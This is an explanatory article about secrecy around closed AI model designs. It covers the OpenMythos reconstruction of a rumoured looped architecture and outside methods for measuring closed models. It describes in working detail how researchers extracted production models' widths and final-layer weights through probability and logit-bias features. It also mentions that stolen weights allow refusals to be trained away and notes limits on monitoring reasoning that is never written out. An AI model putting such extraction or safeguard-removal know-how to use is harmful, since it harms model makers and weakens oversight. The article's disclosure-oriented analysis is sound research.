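# Public guesses about how closed AI models are built, and whether publishing model internals helps or harms

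## What AI companies keep secret and what outsiders publish about it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make several of the strongest models, sell access to them and publish long documents about how they behave, but much less about how they were built. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its maker's service, while an open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

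Outsiders try to work out the designs that companies keep secret by timing how long the service takes to answer, talking to employees, or reasoning from published research. A reconstruction is a proposed design that someone without access to the model has written out as code or a specification. OpenMythos, a code repository that appeared in 2026, is a reconstruction of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In September 2026, a press report about the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set off a dispute over whether people could still supervise that model's reasoning. Whether such claims help or harm depends a good deal on which part of a model they concern and where they come from.

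### The kinds of model internals

Model internals are everything about an AI model that a user cannot see from its answers. The most valuable part is the weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training. Someone who has the weights and the code that runs them can use the model without paying its maker, retrain it for another purpose, or train away its refusals. The architecture specifies which layers the model has, how they connect, and how often each one runs. Someone with only the architecture can build a model with the same structure, but it does nothing useful until somebody pays to train it.

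The parameter count, or number of weights, lets outsiders estimate how much memory and computing power a model needs, and so what each answer costs its maker. A competitor with enough computers could use the training data and recipe to try to build a model of similar ability. The surrounding software consists of the filters, hidden instructions and routing between the user and the weights, and someone who knows how it works can try to get around it.

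Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model released in July 2026 by a lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, illustrates the practical value of publishing model internals. Because its weights and code are public, an outside user could find five undocumented settings and make the model repeat its layers more often than it had been trained to, as described in *Undocumented config params + two questions on loop depth and length-control RL*. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes how other outsiders found the model unusable on Apple computers and repaired it themselves, starting with five bugs. Nobody outside Anthropic could make such changes to Claude. Much of Nanbeige's training recipe is also public. Nanbeige LLM Lab (2026) reported in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* that examples of multi-step work with tools made up 5.7% of the material in the first of three tuning stages and 68.9%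 in the last. Competitors who read those figures may be able to skip some of the experiments behind them.

The software around a model can change what a user gets while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one set of weights under two names. Fable, for the general public, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted users, relaxes some of them. A thief who copied the weights would not get that software. The software also makes the model harder to study from outside. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, in most applications of that later model, a question that triggers the cybersecurity safeguards goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and one that triggers the biology safeguards goes to Opus 5. An outsider who asks Fable biology questions may therefore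 be measuring Opus 5 instead.

### Transformers, mixtures of experts and loops

Nearly every current large language model is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its internal state. These states pass through a stack of layers. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, each layer (he calls it a "block") contains attention, a feedforward module, normalization and shortcut connections. Attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens. The feedforward module works on each token separately, normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range, and the shortcuts carry the earlier state forward so that each layer only has to adjust it. After the last layer, the model turns the final state into probabilities for the next token, selects a token, adds it to the text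 and repeats the process. The number of layers therefore limits how much step-by-step computing the model can do before it outputs another token.

A mixture of experts replaces the single feedforward module in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B has 25.2 billion weights but uses about 3.8 billion of them for any one token, because each of these layers picks eight experts out of 128 and always runs one more that all tokens share. This reduces computation, but the computer still has to store every expert because the next token may need different ones. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the model scores 82.6, against 85.2 for a 31-billion-weight sibling that uses all its weights every time. A mixture of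 experts therefore has two valid sizes, its total weights and the weights it uses per token, which here differ by a factor of more than six. A claim about a closed model's "size" is hard to test if it does not specify which one.

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B has 22 layers and runs the state through all of them twice, for 44 layer applications. This saves the memory that the weights of 22 more layers would take up, but not much else. Raschka points out that the model needs about as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer model. Its cache, which stores intermediate results about earlier tokens, is also about as large, because each pass needs its own entries. Nanbeige LLM Lab tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved its size, but the model then gained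 less from looping. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* reports that on an Apple machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, the doubled memory for attention ruled out the long stretches of reasoning that agent work needs.

The lab settled on two passes through the loop because more of them added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Its new base model scores 63.8 on MMLU-Pro, up from 47.6 for the earlier Nanbeige4-3B, but the lab had also improved the training text, so the jump does not show how much of the gain came from looping. Crediting a closed model's abilities to a rumoured design is much less reliable, because outsiders lack the published report and downloadable weights they have for this model.

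### Five sources of public claims

Public claims about closed models come from five kinds of source, which differ in what a reader can check.

- Official disclosure is a statement that the maker puts out under its own name. The maker chooses what to include, and can be accurate and vague at once.
- In a leak, internal material gets out against the maker's wishes: a design document, some code, the weights themselves. The reader can inspect the material and has to ask whether it is genuine.
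- A press report citing insiders passes on what people with access told a journalist, and usually only the journalist knows who they were and how much they had seen. The claim that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer reached the public this way, through the news outlet The Information. Raschka thinks the claim is very probably right and still files it as "just a rumor or scoop, with no official confirmation".
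- Measurement from outside means sending a model queries, recording things like speed or output, and working back to the design. Other people can repeat it, though the step from the numbers to the design rests on assumptions.
- A guess rests on general knowledge of the field, and on no evidence from the particular model that would rule out the alternatives.

Guesses about closed models can look like confirmed facts. *Google DeepMind Gemini*, a page on the site LifeArchitect.ai, describes Google's first Gemini models in the form of a specification sheet. The entry for parameter count begins "Alan estimates: 1.5T", which fairly labels that figure as a guess. The entry then lists figures for four versions of the model, from 1.8 billion to 1.5 trillion, without labeling them individually. If someone copies a single line from that list, their readers can't tell whether the number is an estimate.

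A guess that happens to be right is a harder case. In March 2023, the month OpenAI announced GPT-4, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) considered how the model worked. It estimated that a single network of the size under discussion would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of training text, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. Partly for that reason, and partly from experience using the model, the paper speculated that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts.

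Even if this is correct, it was a guess in March 2023, because "guess" describes how someone arrived at a claim, not whether it is true. If OpenAI confirmed it, the reason to believe it would be the confirmation. A correct guess would also be little evidence that the method works. There were two main candidates, one ordinary network or a mixture of experts, so a coin flip would do nearly as well, and the correct answer leaves open how many experts there are, how large they are and how many run at once. The argument about training text also looks weaker now, because Nanbeige LLM Lab trained its 3-billion-parameter model on 28 trillion tokens, the amount that had seemed out of reach. A reader who treats a true conclusion as support for the weak premise behind it will trust the next guess too much.

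Many claims combine press reports with analysts' guesses. A journalist may repeat an analyst's guess, or an analyst may start from a press report and add reasons for finding it plausible. It makes sense to trace such a claim back to the first person who had evidence about the model itself, though sometimes nobody had any.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, and then adjusted using human feedback. It withheld further details of the architecture (including the size), the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. One graph in the report shows how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's error rate from much smaller models, but it gives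 computing only as a fraction of the amount used for GPT-4, without revealing that amount.

OpenAI cited competition and safety together without saying which details it withheld for which reason, so the safety reason is hard to assess. A rival would clearly gain from knowing the architecture, but it is much harder to see what a criminal could do with it without the weights. The company conceded that secrecy had a scientific downside, and it planned to show further details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

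The 2026 documents are far longer but no more open about design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safety tests at length, but its section on data and training has only a few general paragraphs, which describe diverse and filtered datasets followed by reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. The section gives no architecture or parameter count. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names the broad types of training data and the date at which the model's knowledge ends, but its training section also gives no design details. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the preceding version's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Little seems to have changed with version 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that version's card, Mowshowitz (2026) titles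 the relevant part "The Usual Model Training Summary".

Google has been somewhat more forthcoming. It says its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, are mixtures of experts, and its model cards can include an entry for architecture, though the entry may give little detail. For Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that it builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash and referred the reader to that model's card. Google DeepMind discloses more about its open-weight Gemma 4 family, including the five sizes and the types of architecture. Withholding the architecture would achieve little, since anyone who downloads the files can count the layers.

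### Information that can help and harm

Dual-use information can be used for both good and harm. A description of a software flaw is a standard example, because the vendor needs it to fix the flaw and an attacker can use it to break in. Details of a model's design may also be dual-use. If a company published the number of steps its model computes between one readable word and the next, safety researchers would know how much reasoning can go on unseen, and rival companies would know what to build.

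The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a related term, "information hazard", in a 2011 paper, for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A guess about how a model is built can be an information hazard only if it is correct, though its writer may not know that it is. A wrong guess can still waste a researcher's month or mislead a regulator. Someone deciding whether to publish a guess therefore has to weight the harm it would do if correct by the probability that it is correct. Bostrom also separated data hazards, which come from specific data such as the genome of a deadly virus, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea even without the details. Stolen weights belong in the first group, whereas "run the layers twice" is an idea, and anyone who uses it still has to pay the full cost of training.

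Publishing a model's internals, or a guess at them, raises four questions whose answers may differ. Does it help researchers understand such models or improve on them? Does it help competitors catch up with the maker? Does it help people who want to misuse AI do anything they could not already do? Does it help overseers (the regulators, auditors and safety staff who must judge whether a model is under control)?

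## OpenMythos, a guess at Claude Mythos written as code

### The rumour and the score behind it

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 only to partner organisations that maintain important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Most people who wondered how Anthropic had built it could not try it, so they had to work from the company's documents.

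On 12 April, an X account called God of Prompt suggested that Mythos might be a looped transformer, according to Blockchain News (2026). The post cited *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, a paper from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The post's main evidence was a graph search test on which Mythos scored 80%, compared with 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, and 21.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

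Those three scores are genuine; Anthropic reports them in the system card for Mythos Preview. The test, GraphWalks, gives the model a long list of links between nodes named with meaningless strings of characters, and asks it to find every node a given number of links from a starting node. The usual method is breadth-first search, which finds the nodes one link away, then the nodes one link from those, and so on. The scores in the rumour are for the longest problems, which run from 256,000 tokens to about a million.

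Looping is a natural guess here because breadth-first search repeats one operation and a looped transformer repeats one set of layers. Each pass through the loop could in principle take one more step along the graph. An ordinary transformer has to learn the step separately in every layer that performs it, and its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take.

The scores are less comparable than they look, though. Anthropic took the GPT-5.4 figure from OpenAI's documents or a public leaderboard, but for the Claude models it corrected an ambiguity in the scoring formula and reworded the question. The comparison between Mythos and Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a leaderboard of published scores, lists Opus 4.6 at 61.5% on problems longer than 128,000 tokens and Mythos at the same 80%. Shorter problems could explain Opus's higher score there, but they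 should also have raised Mythos's. If 61.5% is the fairer figure, the gap shrinks from 41 points to less than 19. Outsiders could not have settled this by running the test, even with access to the model, because half the problems are too long for Anthropic's public service.

### The design

Kye Gomez, founder of the AI-agent company Swarms, turned the rumour into a working program called OpenMythos and announced it on 21 April. The program opens with a disclaimer that it is based "solely on publicly available research and speculation" and has no connection to Anthropic. Anyone can install it with one command and build a model in one of seven sizes, from one billion to one trillion parameters.

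The design has three stages. A few opening layers run once and turn the input text into an internal state, which Gomez labels e. A looped block then runs up to a set number of times, and a few closing layers run once and predict the next token. Geiping and colleagues had published much the same layout in 2025. According to Raschka, their 3.5-billion-parameter model has two opening layers, four looped and two closing, and it feeds the output of the opening layers back in at the start of every loop. Gomez's reading list does not include their paper.

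Each pass through the loop updates the internal state h by this rule:

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + Transformer(h(t), e)

Here t counts the loops, and A and B are multipliers the model learns in training. The first term carries forward part of the state from the previous pass. The second adds the original input again, which keeps the state from drifting away from that input over many passes. The third is an ordinary set of transformer layers, which do the main computation.

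Gomez treats each pass as equivalent to one written step of reasoning, except that the model writes nothing down. Gomez cites a proof by Saunshi and colleagues (2025) that a looped model can simulate a given number of written reasoning steps in the same number of loops. The proof shows what such a model could do with the right weights, but it does not show that training will find those weights, or that one loop in a real model accomplishes as much as one sentence of reasoning.

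Looping might explain how a model reasons deeply, but Gomez thinks it does not explain how Mythos can cover code, law and literature. OpenMythos therefore makes every feedforward module in the looped block a mixture of experts, following a 2024 paper by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The router can choose different experts on each pass, so two passes through the same weights can do different things. Gomez estimates that Mythos uses about 5% of its weights for any one token, but gives no source for the figure.

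Two more features help the passes differ from one another. The layers receive a signal indicating the current pass, an idea Gomez credits to a post on X. Each pass also has a small set of extra weights that slightly adjusts the shared weights, a method from *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* by Bae and colleagues (2024).

The last borrowed part is early stopping, from *Universal Transformers* by Dehghani and colleagues (2018), which also introduced the basic idea of repeating one transformer layer. After each loop, a small learned function gives every token a probability of halting. The model adds these up and stops working on a token once the total passes a threshold, so easy tokens can leave the loop earlier than hard ones. Gomez writes that "Mythos almost certainly has some version of this", because running the maximum number of loops on every input would be impractical. This assumes that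 Mythos loops and that its maximum is high. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which always makes two passes, has no halting mechanism.

The number of loops is probably the boldest part of the guess. The smallest version of OpenMythos allows 16 and the largest allows 64, whereas published models have mostly used fewer loops as they grew. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post, includes a research survey written by Claude Fable. According to the survey, the 3.5-billion-parameter model from Geiping and colleagues averaged 32 loops in training, while Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026 and the largest looped model published by then, uses two. ByteDance's looped model, from the paper that inspired the rumour, uses four. Nobody has published a test of many loops at the scale of Mythos, so 64 could still work, but little in the literature suggests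 that it would.

### Keeping the loop stable

When a model repeats the same layers, any growth in its internal state compounds. If each pass makes the state 5% larger, ten passes make it 63% larger, and training can collapse. Gomez takes the remedy from Parcae, a method that Prairie and colleagues published in April 2026. According to The Sequence's newsletter *Last Week in AI*, Parcae limits the size of the multipliers in the update rule, and the researchers work at the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI.

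The multiplier that matters most is A. In this design A is a diagonal matrix, which amounts to a list of separate multipliers, one for each number in the internal state. Suppose that the other two terms together add the same amount, c, on every pass, and that the state starts near zero. After one pass the state is c. After two it is c + A·c, and after T passes it is

c × (1 + A + A² + … + A^(T−1)).

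If A is below 1, each new term is smaller than the last and the sum levels off at c/(1 − A). If A is exactly 1, the state grows by c on every pass, and if A is above 1, it grows exponentially. So every entry of A has to stay below 1 in absolute value.

Parcae guarantees that A stays between 0 and 1 by computing it as A = exp(−exp(a)), where a is a number the model learns. Whatever value a takes during training, exp(a) is positive, so −exp(a) is negative, and the exponential of a negative number is always between 0 and 1.

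However, the guarantee covers only A. The derivation leaves out the transformer layers inside the loop, which could still inflate the state by themselves. Even so, Gomez reports that in the Parcae research, every training run that broke down had learned an A of 1 or more, while every successful run had kept A below 1.

According to OpenMythos, Parcae is "the most likely class of solution Anthropic used" to train Mythos. Anthropic cannot have got it from the Parcae paper, which came out in April, because its staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, according to the system card. If Mythos is looped, Anthropic must have found its own way to keep the loop stable, which may or may not resemble Parcae's.

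### Running the code

OpenMythos ships without trained weights, so a fresh copy has Gomez's design but random weights, and it writes gibberish. Blockchain News (2026) later quoted Gomez as saying in April that the team was training a version with 3 billion parameters and planned to publish everything it produced. The training script for that size targets 30 billion tokens, about one nine-hundredth of what Nanbeige LLM Lab used for a model of similar size.

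A blogger, Jokela, ran the one-billion version on a home computer in April 2026 to find out what could be learned from the code. The model had 1,064,028,034 parameters. Jokela first checked the starting value of A. The learned number a starts at zero, so each entry of A should start at exp(−1), or 0.3679, and all of them did.

Jokela then set A to several values by hand, switched off early stopping, and recorded the size of the internal state after each of eight loops. The size after the first loop was about 91 for every value of A. The last column of the table shows what the formula above predicts if every loop adds 91.

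| Value of A | Size measured after eight loops | 91 × (1 + A + … + A⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 144 | 144 |
| 0.9 | 517 | 518 |
| 1.0 | 726 | 728 |
| 1.2 | 1,498 | 1,501 |
| 1.5 | 4,476 | 4,482 |
| 2.0 | 23,232 | 23,205 |

The two columns agree to within 0.3%, which is good evidence that Gomez coded the update rule correctly. The agreement also shows that the growth depends almost entirely on the value of A and very little on the rest of the model. Any network that uses this rule, and whose layers add a steady amount on each pass, would give the same figures even if it had learned nothing.

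Jokela wrote that 16 loops with A at 2 would push the state to about ten million, but was wrong that this would exceed the limit of bfloat16, the number format in use. bfloat16 can hold numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Ten million would exceed the limit of float16, the older format that OpenMythos uses on older graphics cards, which can only hold numbers up to 65,504.

Another check tested whether the loops change the output. The untrained model's top-ranked next token after one loop matched the one after 16 loops at 35% of positions. The match rose to 73% after three loops and 96% after twelve, so the loops change the output, which gradually settles. Because the weights are random, this settling has nothing to do with reasoning. When A is 0.37, the state reaches about 94% of its final size by the third loop, so later loops have little to change.

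In the most ambitious test, Jokela trained three small models that differed only in how they handled A. Each ran for 300 steps at a deliberately high learning rate, so each step changed the weights a lot. One model used Parcae's formula. The other two learned A directly, with no constraint on its size, starting from 0.368 and 0.95. The Parcae model kept a learning signal throughout, and its largest A never went much above 0.5. In the other two, the learning signal fell to zero within 20 steps and stayed there. Jokela took this as confirmation that training fails without the constraint.

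The result does not support that conclusion very well. In the model that started from 0.95, A rose above 1, to about 1.3. In the model that started from 0.368, A never exceeded 0.749 at any recorded step, well within the safe range, but the model still stopped learning. Something other than an A above 1 must have stopped it, and the same thing may have stopped the other model too. One possible cause is the high learning rate, which moves A much further per step when the model learns A directly. Repeating the test with lower learning rates and several random starts would help identify the cause, as would adding a fourth model that learns A directly but caps it just below 1.

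The training text adds to the difficulty because it was random. If all 512 tokens in the vocabulary were equally common, the best possible prediction is to give every token the same probability, which is what the two failed models ended up doing. Their error of 6.238 is the natural logarithm of 512, the lowest that any model could expect on fresh text of this kind. The vanished learning signal is better evidence that something broke, because random text should have kept pushing the weights in different directions. A test on real text would have shown whether the models could still learn useful patterns.

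Jokela also found a limit by accident. A request for 24 loops crashed the program at the seventeenth, because the table that holds each loop's small set of extra weights has only 16 rows. Gomez advertises that a looped model can think for longer than it did in training, for example by training on five-step problems and then solving ten-step ones with more loops. But in this code, whoever builds the model has to set the maximum number of loops in advance, and any rows that training never reaches stay random. The OpenMythos sample code sets a maximum of four loops and then tries to run eight, which would likely cause the same crash in the version Jokela ran.

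Early stopping made no measurable difference to speed. The program leaves the loop only when every token in the input has halted, which almost never happened with 128 tokens. Processing those tokens took 141 milliseconds with one loop and 2,071 with sixteen, so the time rose almost in proportion to the number of loops. A trained model might halt tokens at better points, but one difficult token would still keep the loop running for all the others.

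### Coherent code and the truth about Mythos

Most of these checks compare the code with the published formulas behind it, and the crash and the early stopping show how the program behaves in practice. The results show that the parts of OpenMythos mostly fit together and do what Gomez intended. They would be the same if Mythos were an ordinary transformer, because the checks don't use any facts about Mythos. Jokela drew the same conclusion.

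If someone published a rival reconstruction with a hundred ordinary layers, each run once, it would also install, match the papers it cited and stay numerically stable. Both reconstructions would pass these checks, even though at most one could be right about Mythos.

A result supports a guess only if it is more likely when the guess is true than when it is false. Suppose, with illustrative figures that nobody has measured, that a reader starts with a 10% chance that Mythos is looped, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a jump like the one on GraphWalks is twice as likely from a looped model as from an ordinary one. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds by two and gets 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18%, so looping is still unlikely. The odds would become even only if the jump were nine times as likely from a looped model. A successful run of OpenMythos is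 equally likely whether or not Mythos is looped, so it doesn't change the odds.

The result depends as much on the starting probability as on the evidence. After The Information reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is looped, a reader could reasonably have started higher, since other leading labs may also find looping worthwhile. With a starting probability of 30%, the same evidence gives 46%.

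It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. Mythos improved on many tests at once, but the jumps probably share causes, such as better training, so once a reader knows about one of them, the others add little. Someone who treated four of the jumps as independent evidence, each doubling the odds, would go from 10% to 64%. The people spreading the rumour also picked GraphWalks from a table of more than a dozen results because it suited the theory. In a table that long, some result will usually seem to fit whatever design people have in mind.

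The score is weaker evidence for looping if other explanations also account for it, and several do so quite well. The simplest is that Mythos worked the problems out in writing. Anthropic ran its tests with the model's thinking at maximum effort, so Mythos could have listed the nodes one link away, used that list to find the next set, and continued this way without a built-in loop. According to OpenMythos, Mythos handles problems with many steps "without explicit chain-of-thought", but the scores cited in the rumour don't support this. In a risk report published the same day as the system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos could solve much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it.

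Mythos may also be better at reading very long inputs. It scored 97.7% at the same lengths on a simpler GraphWalks task, which asks only for the nodes that link directly to a given one. Looping should matter much less there because the task takes a single step. Anthropic's summary table has no matching score for Opus 4.6. That score would help to tell the two explanations apart. If Opus also did badly on the one-step task, better reading would explain much of the improvement. If Opus did almost as well as Mythos on that task and fell behind only when it had to take many steps, looping would look more plausible, but so would an improvement in written reasoning.

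General improvement from more computing, better data or a larger model could also explain the GraphWalks result. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, a wider gap than on GraphWalks. GPT-5.4 had already reached 95.2% on the Olympiad, despite its low score on graph search. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Mythos cut the distance to a perfect score from 19.2 points to 6.1. On GraphWalks, it cut the distance from 61.3 points to 20. Both are reductions by a factor of about three, so the graph test does not stand out by this measure. A supporter of the looping theory could answer that looping helps with every kind of reasoning, but then GraphWalks would be no more useful as a clue than other reasoning tests.

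Raschka thinks that GPT-6 Astra succeeded mainly because of better training recipes and data, and that looping helped only a little, if at all. Likewise, even if Mythos is looped, the loop may not be why it scores well.

Anthropic could also have trained Mythos on similar puzzles. A program can generate unlimited graph problems with their answers, and the company uses synthetic data. No public evidence shows that it trained Mythos on this kind of problem or that Mythos uses looping.

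Large jumps on this test do not seem to be especially rare, either. Opus 4.6's score was 1.8 times GPT-5.4's, and Mythos's was 2.1 times Opus 4.6's. The first ratio is less reliable because of the differences in scoring, but people who spread the rumour treated only the second as a sign of a new architecture. Given all this, "twice as likely" seems a generous figure for the GraphWalks evidence.

As far as is known, Anthropic has not publicly confirmed or denied the guess. The closest thing to a comment is a passage in its April risk report, published five days before the rumour. Anthropic argued there that any reasoning missing from the model's written text must happen within a single forward pass (one complete run of the computation that produces a token), and that this limits how sophisticated the reasoning can be. A looped model also completes all its loops within one forward pass, so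 the statement is true of both looped and ordinary models. It would be an odd reassurance about a model that ran its layers 64 times, which perhaps counts slightly against the more extreme versions of OpenMythos, but it is hardly evidence against a model that loops twice. Anthropic also removed passages from the report to protect its intellectual property, so its silence about the architecture is about what one would expect whether or not the model is looped. In early September, a reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* was still asking whether anyone had found a plausible refutation of the Mythos theory or further hints in its favour.

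## Measuring a closed model from outside

Researchers can first test a method for measuring closed models on open-weight models, whose size and design are public. If the method estimates 490 billion parameters for a model that has 70 billion, they learn that it can be off by a factor of seven before they use it on a model whose size is secret. Nobody could test OpenMythos this way, because Gomez had no procedure for working out the design of a known model. A method that works on open models may still fail on closed ones, which may be much larger, trained differently, or run on unfamiliar hardware.

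### Finding a model's width from its output scores

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which determines that token's probability. It computes the scores from its internal state, a list of numbers whose length is called the model's width. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The final layer turns the 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores using only multiplication by fixed weights and addition, so the scores can't all vary independently.

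Suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens, and its final layer turns the state (x, y) into the scores x, y, x + y, 2x + y and x + 3y. The state (1, 0) gives the scores 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, and the state (0, 1) gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 3. The state (2, 3) gives 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, which is twice the first list plus three times the second. Every other list the model can produce is also a mixture of those two. The number of lists needed to make all the others is called the rank, and here it equals the width. An outsider can therefore find the width by collecting lists of scores until each new one is a mixture of those already collected.

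Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six open models. For five of them, the estimated width was off by at most one. The estimate for GPT-2 Small was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

Commercial services did not provide full lists of scores. However, OpenAI and Google let users see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, and the team could combine these two features to work out the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, it measured five of the company's models. Finding the width cost about $1 for ada (1,024) and about $2 for babbage (2,048). For $4 and $12 respectively, the team also recovered the weights of these models' final layers, up to a transformation that cannot be determined from the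 scores. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

Those widths also support some older estimates. In 2021 EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, ran OpenAI's commercial models through standard tests and compared the results with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which covered models of several stated sizes. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, ada scored 43.4% and the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored 43.6%. EleutherAI estimated that ada had about 350 million parameters and babbage 1.3 billion. In the GPT-3 paper, models of those sizes have widths of 1,024 and 2,048, the same widths Carlini's team found. The next size up from 350 million has a width of 1,536, so the match is good evidence for the ada estimate. The team did not test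 the two larger models, curie and davinci, so its results can't be used to check EleutherAI's estimates for those (6.7 billion and 175 billion). The old estimates also don't apply to later models with similar names. For example, babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, narrower than the original babbage.

Someone who steals the final layer gets very little of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, that layer holds 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because the argument about mixtures fails for earlier layers, which also perform operations other than simple multiplication and addition.

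The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how the companies responded. The researchers warned them in December 2023, and by early March 2024 both Google and OpenAI had limited how users could combine the two features. This made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let users adjust token scores, so the attack did not work on its models.

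A company could also mislead anyone who tries to measure its model. Carlini and colleagues showed that they could make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 dimensions wide by adding dimensions filled with noise, which barely changed its predictions. An outside measurement of width is therefore more convincing when the maker confirms it, as OpenAI did.

### Measuring with less access

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) showed that closing off those features did not hide everything. Its method, NightVision, needs only the probability of each token the model produces and the time it takes to respond. To find the width, the researchers use odd prompts that make the next token very unpredictable, and sample that token repeatedly for each prompt. Eventually many of the same tokens turn up for many different prompts. This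 gives the researchers a partial table of scores, and they can apply the same argument about rank to it.

Response times then give a rough idea of the depth, or number of layers. When a prompt is very long, a model spends most of its time reading it, and the time T before the first token appears is roughly

T = β × layers × (prompt length)² × width + α.

The researchers estimate the constants α and β from open models. Once they know the width and have timed the closed model, the number of layers is the only unknown. They then estimate the parameter count by assuming the model has the same general layout as LLaMA.

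On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, width estimates were off by 23% on average, though four were exact. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, so a typical estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model might be 4 or 12 billion. The 53% figure assumes that the width is already accurate. When the researchers ran the method from start to finish, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. Depth oddly came out better with a less accurate width, which suggests that these averages depend a good deal on which models they cover.

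The method is also expensive. It used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the earlier attack to get within 30% of the width, and the largest runs took about 800 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $800,000 for one model. Estimating the width takes almost all of these tokens, since the timing part needs only about 10 million.

Timing is probably the weaker part for real closed models. The constant β depends on the chips and software that run the model, which Ellis and colleagues controlled in their own tests but an outsider would not know. Even in those tests, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β from the others. The researchers write that they have not tested the timing method across varied serving setups.

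### Testing memory of famous books

An outsider can test how much text a model has memorized even without seeing its probabilities. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models fragments of famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and checked whether the models predicted the next word correctly. These texts appear in nearly every large training collection, so Nikolić assumes all the models have seen them about equally often and that differences in recall come mainly from model size.

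A model might also guess the next word because it is good at English in general. To allow for this, Nikolić measured accuracy on little-known texts and subtracted it, but kept the original scores too, because the subtraction adds noise. Nikolić then used a standard statistical method to combine hundreds of scores per model, covering many texts and fragment lengths, into a single index. On 19 open models that don't use a mixture of experts, a curve fitted to this index matched their known sizes closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A separate test for judging which of two models is larger had precision and recall of around 90%.

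Nikolić presents the results as lower bounds. A model needs enough weights to store the text it reproduces, but it may have many more that store other things. On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true size. This is encouraging, but a method that failed on one model in ten would still pass all 16 tests about 19% of the time. The bound could be too high for a model trained unusually hard on classic books. Nikolić also acknowledges that if the reference models had differed more in training length than in size, the index would have measured training length rather than size.

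Lower bounds can refute a claim that a closed model is small, but not a claim that it is enormous. Nikolić applied the method to 21 closed models and concluded that some companies' models had grown a lot between generations, while others stayed under strict size limits. Lower bounds alone do not establish either conclusion, since a bound can stay flat while a model doubles in size, or rise because the company trained the new model for longer.

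### Testing knowledge of obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) also estimates models' size from what they have memorized, but it tests them on facts that few models can recall. Li, chief scientist at the start-up Pine AI, reasoned that better training can teach a small model to solve equations, but that a model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened and has to store it. Earlier research suggests that models can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so larger models should recall rarer facts.

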